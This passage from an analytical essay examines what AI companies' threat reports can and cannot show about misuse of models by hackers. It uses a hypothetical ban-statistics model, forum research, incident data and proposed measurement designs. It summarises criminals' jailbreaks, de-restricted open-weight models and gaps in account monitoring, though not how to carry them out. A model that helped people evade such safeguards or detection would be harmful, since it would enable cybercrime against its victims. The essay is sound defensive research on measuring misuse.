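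|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A, unskilled | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 | 50 (half) | 50 |
| World A, skilled | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 | 9 (a tenth) | 81 |
| World B, unskilled | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 | 50 (half) | 50 |
| World B, skilled | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 | 9 (18%) | 41 |

In World A, safeguards mainly stop unskilled users, while in World B they stop half of all users regardless of skill. The company bans 50 unskilled and 9 skilled users in both worlds, so it could publish the same threat report in either. Studying the 59 accounts more closely wouldn't show which world it is, because the two worlds differ in the people who were never banned.

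Rearranging the relation shows what the company would need to know:

share stopped early = 1 − banned ÷ (tried × share detected)

For unskilled users in World A, that is 1 − 50 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 90%. To calculate this, the company has to know how many people tried and what share it detected of those who got through. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If bans of skilled users doubled from 9 to 18, more of them might be trying, fewer might be giving up, or the company might have become twice as good at finding them.

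The relation also uses the number of people, but companies ban accounts, and there can be more or fewer accounts than people. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator was one person with 29 accounts, while more than a dozen customers used one reseller's account.

Publishers then choose which cases to write about, and Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel. Suppose a company describes one in 50 of its unskilled cases and one in three of its skilled ones. Its report on the 59 bans would cover three skilled users and one unskilled user, although 85% of the banned users were unskilled. A publisher that wanted to show how AI helps beginners could instead choose mostly unskilled users from the same bans.

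### Changing detection, uncertain skill and commercial interest

Guru and colleagues report that after the 832-account study, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the riskiest users and expanded its monitoring to cover the behaviour that distinguished them. Future bans will therefore probably include more high-risk users even if the people misusing Claude stay the same. Anthropic has also begun blocking forbidden hacking requests immediately on its most capable models, which could have the opposite effect by stopping people before they leave much evidence.

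Estimates of skill are another weak point, since a beginner whose code came from a model may look like an expert. If investigators wrongly classed one in five of the banned unskilled users in either world as skilled, they would count 40 bans of unskilled users and 19 of skilled users. Skilled users would then seem to make up 32% of bans instead of 15%.

Attribution to a government can also be uncertain. OpenAI could not establish which institution was behind one of the two Chinese groups in its June 2026 report. It also linked that group to fake X accounts that claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The evidence was that the fake accounts had repeatedly amplified the group's own X accounts, and that accounts from both sets had quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. None of these fake accounts seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models,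 so OpenAI relied on public behaviour, which other researchers could at least examine.

That case also shows that a company can have a commercial interest in what it reports. OpenAI was investigating a campaign against itself, and the other Chinese group was attacking the data centres its business depends on. OpenAI presented both as attacks on American technological leadership. However, it put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale and reported little or no engagement with most of the posts, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would be unlikely to do.

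AI companies have conflicting incentives when they report misuse. Frightening cases attract attention and may strengthen the argument for closed models, but every case also reveals a failure of the company's own safeguards. The safest case to publish is probably one in which the company caught a dangerous user. Published reports are therefore likely to cover more operations that ended in a ban than operations that finished undisturbed.

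Repetition can make the evidence look broader than it is. Verizon's breach review, Mishcon de Reya's briefing and TechTarget's article on attackers' use of familiar techniques all draw on the same Anthropic bans. Verizon also used its own breach records for comparison, but treating the three publications as separate confirmations would count Anthropic's observations several times.

Threat reports have no comparison group, so even a complete list of users who got past the safeguards would not show what those users could have done without AI.

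### A criminal exploit made with an unknown model

Evidence from outside the developers' account records can fill some of these gaps. The best-known example is the criminal exploit that Google reported in May 2026. Several prominent groups had planned the attack together, using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser, and it let an attacker who already had a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login.

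The developer had written an exception that contradicted the program's login rule. Ordinary testing tools look for crashes and unsafe input, but this code neither crashed nor mishandled input. Google says leading models are increasingly good at detecting such contradictions because they can infer what a programmer intended.

Google has stronger evidence that a model helped write the exploit than that a model helped find the flaw. The style of the code suggests a model helped write it, though Google believes that model was not Gemini. But a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google's only other evidence that a model helped find the flaw is that models are good at finding flaws of this kind.

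It isn't clear what stopped the attack. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that the attempt was thwarted, but Google says only that its discovery may have prevented the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack.

The case shows that skilled criminals can get serious help from a model without appearing in Google's account records. But because nobody has identified the model, outsiders can't tell whether the criminals got past a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model that had none.

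John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that for every such flaw traced to AI there are "probably many more out there", according to Axios. This is plausible, because the method finds only people who leave traces. Google recognised AI's part in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, from comments in the code that described whole sections as doing nothing. A related program, LONGSTREAM, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, apparently to hide its real purpose among harmless activity.

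Account monitoring is more likely to find heavy users such as APT45, a North Korean military group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. A group that made few requests and tidied its code might avoid detection through either its account or its code.

### What criminals say on forums

Criminal forums are a better place than banned accounts to look for people who tried AI and gave up. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI since ChatGPT's release. They found 97,895 relevant threads up to December 2025 and later extended the sample to July 2026. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of the original threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

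Researchers studying cybercrime forums found little evidence that AI had helped beginners into technical cybercrime. Forum members who could already program used AI to save time on ordinary coding, much as they had used search engines and reference sheets before. Beginners often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code or what to ask for next. Many had little reason to struggle with AI-generated code, because other criminals already supplied ready-made scripts. Members often discussed chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but rarely described anyone using them successfully.

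The study also found that, from late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but these models were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave much worse results. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder large-scale misuse, even when people can get past them fairly easily.

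This finding is the strongest outside evidence that safeguards do some good. The researchers have no product to defend and are openly critical of the AI industry. They describe the finding as perhaps counter-intuitive for a critical paper. It also partly supports the idea that safeguards mainly stop people with little skill, since much of the frustration came from ordinary forum members.

But safeguards were only one of the obstacles beginners faced, and some would still fail if AI companies removed them. A beginner who gets an answer but can't use it was not stopped by a refusal, and one who buys a ready-made script may never ask an AI for help. The forum study doesn't separate the effect of refusals from the effect of ignorance, so it can't provide the "share stopped early" in the relation.

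The paper finds, as the developers do, that attackers mostly use AI for familiar work, but it differs from Anthropic on how much AI has helped people without skill. Both could accurately describe their own evidence. If 10,000 beginners tried and 1% succeeded, the 100 successes would be enough to fill several threat reports, even while almost everyone on the forums complained of failure.

Evidence from forums is also incomplete. The study covers forums that anyone can join, which leaves out closed groups and state agencies, and people who have found a profitable method may keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally produce a visible trade in tools and guides, and they found no serious malware for sale that used AI while running. That is a good argument about breakthroughs in general, but it could miss individuals. The British-based ransomware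 seller whom Anthropic described advertised on criminal forums but couldn't write the encryption without Claude, and had good reason not to mention that.

In January 2026, forum members began using Claude in large numbers for general programming, as legitimate businesses were doing. Beginners still complained that producing anything useful took substantial expertise, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues found no evidence that AI had caused major disruption in hacking by mid-2026. It had made more difference to fraud, spam and running fake accounts.

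Townsend's account of Google's September report seems to contradict this, since it describes smaller groups working at a scale once associated with states. But its main example fits the forum study's view that AI mostly multiplies existing skill. The example is the group that planned, built and launched a mass theft of login details in under six hours. That group also wrote malware that Google expects other criminals to copy, so its members were not beginners.

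Research on open-weight models is less reassuring about activity that nobody monitors. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied versions of these models that people had altered to remove their restrictions. They found evidence of the altered models in hundreds of malicious applications, some of which produced malicious code or child sexual abuse material. Forum members were also sharing ways to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

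Lin and colleagues show that this activity is substantial, but the forum study suggests that its results are often poor for hacking. A count of applications doesn't measure how many people use them or how well they work. A weaker model may be good enough to do serious harm with sexual material, so the low quality that frustrates hackers offers much less protection there.

### What incident responders found

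Companies that investigate break-ins start with the victim, so they can see an attack regardless of which model the attackers used, if any. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports that attackers used AI to work faster on reconnaissance, social engineering and malware. But Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI, a less dramatic judgement than some from its parent company, Google.

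There is also little sign that AI has transformed how attackers first gain access. In Mandiant's figures, email phishing fell from 14% of cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, even though language models seem obviously useful for it. The number of email phishing cases could have grown only if total cases had more than doubled. Voice phishing, which depends on live conversation, rose to 11%. AI might have contributed to that rise, but the figures don't show how many of the callers used it.

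ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports a more striking figure from IBM. Attackers used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, up 56%, which implies a share of about 16% the year before. The two companies measure different things. An attacker who polishes an email with a chatbot has used AI, even if the breach happened because an employee reused a password. IBM's figure also depends on someone recognising afterwards that AI was involved, which is easier with a fake video than with a well-written message.

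Attacks on software flaws are the most promising place to look for a measurable effect. According to Verizon, they have become the most common way into an organisation. Mishcon de Reya puts them at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and treats the increase as support for Anthropic's findings. The increase is weak evidence by itself, because such attacks have been the most common way in among Mandiant's cases for six consecutive years, starting before ChatGPT existed.

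Newer evidence makes the connection more believable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined statistics on the disclosure and exploitation of flaws, and found that AI is measurably changing how fast they are found and exploited. Mandiant's calmer judgement covers 2025, so the two may differ only because they describe different periods. But defenders also use AI to find flaws, and statistics on flaws can't show how skilled the attackers were or whether a safeguard slowed them down.

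Taken together, the outside sources support the developers' claim that attackers widely use AI to speed up familiar work, but they give less support to the claim that AI has turned many beginners into serious hackers. None of them measures how often a refusal stopped someone.

### The data that would settle the matter

AI companies already have some of the missing data. They could publish how many users made a clearly malicious request, how many of those gave up after a refusal, and how skilled those users seemed. In World A, 910 people stopped early, compared with 150 in World B, so even a rough count would distinguish the two worlds. The company would have to link accounts belonging to the same person and estimate how many refused users were honest. It would also have to allow for the possibility that someone who gave up on one model succeeded with another.

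Return rates after bans would show how long bans keep actors away. Suppose a company bans 100 actors and sees 30 come back. If it recognises only half of those who return, the true return rate is 60%. The company could estimate how many it misses by having testers pose as returning threat actors without warning its investigators. Similar tests, with testers of different skill, would estimate the share of all threat actors that the company detects.

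Companies could also match their cases to estimate how many threat actors they miss. Suppose one company finds 60 actors, another finds 40, and 12 are on both lists. The first company has found 12 of the second company's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all actors, there are about 200 in total, and the two companies together have missed about 112.

This calculation, which biologists use to count wild animals, assumes that all the actors use both companies' models and that each company finds them independently. But companies tip each other off. If tips raised the overlap to 20, the estimated total would fall to 120, and the companies would wrongly conclude that they had missed only 40. To avoid this error, they would have to record which cases began with a tip and leave those out.

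Criminals' prices could provide an outside check on how well safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for forbidden images, because better safeguards should raise those prices. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Stronger safeguards may have made working accounts scarcer, but Google also describes growing demand, which would raise prices too. If fewer accounts were sold as prices rose, scarcity would be the likelier cause.

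A controlled test would answer the question about skill most directly. Researchers could recruit beginners and experts, give them a safe imitation of a harmful task, and randomly assign them to a model with safeguards, the same model without them, or no AI at all. Imagine these success rates:

| | No AI | Model with safeguards | Model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 8% | 10% | 40% |
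| Experts | 65% | 70% | 80% |

The safeguards would have stopped three-quarters of the beginners who could otherwise have succeeded with the model, but only an eighth of the experts. The comparison with no AI would also show that the safeguarded model barely helped beginners.

Such a test would be much easier to run with beginners than with experts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the safeguards' effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 30 beginners in each of the two groups using a model. Detecting the smaller effect on experts would take about 290 of them in each group, and few organisations could recruit that many skilled hackers, let alone virologists.

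The participants would also need enough time and a good reason to keep trying. An extortionist can spend a month rewording requests and buying new accounts, so a volunteer who gives up after an afternoon does not represent one well. Researchers could pay participants who succeed, let the test run for weeks, and give some participants replacement accounts or a second model. They could then measure how much persistence and access matter at each level of skill.
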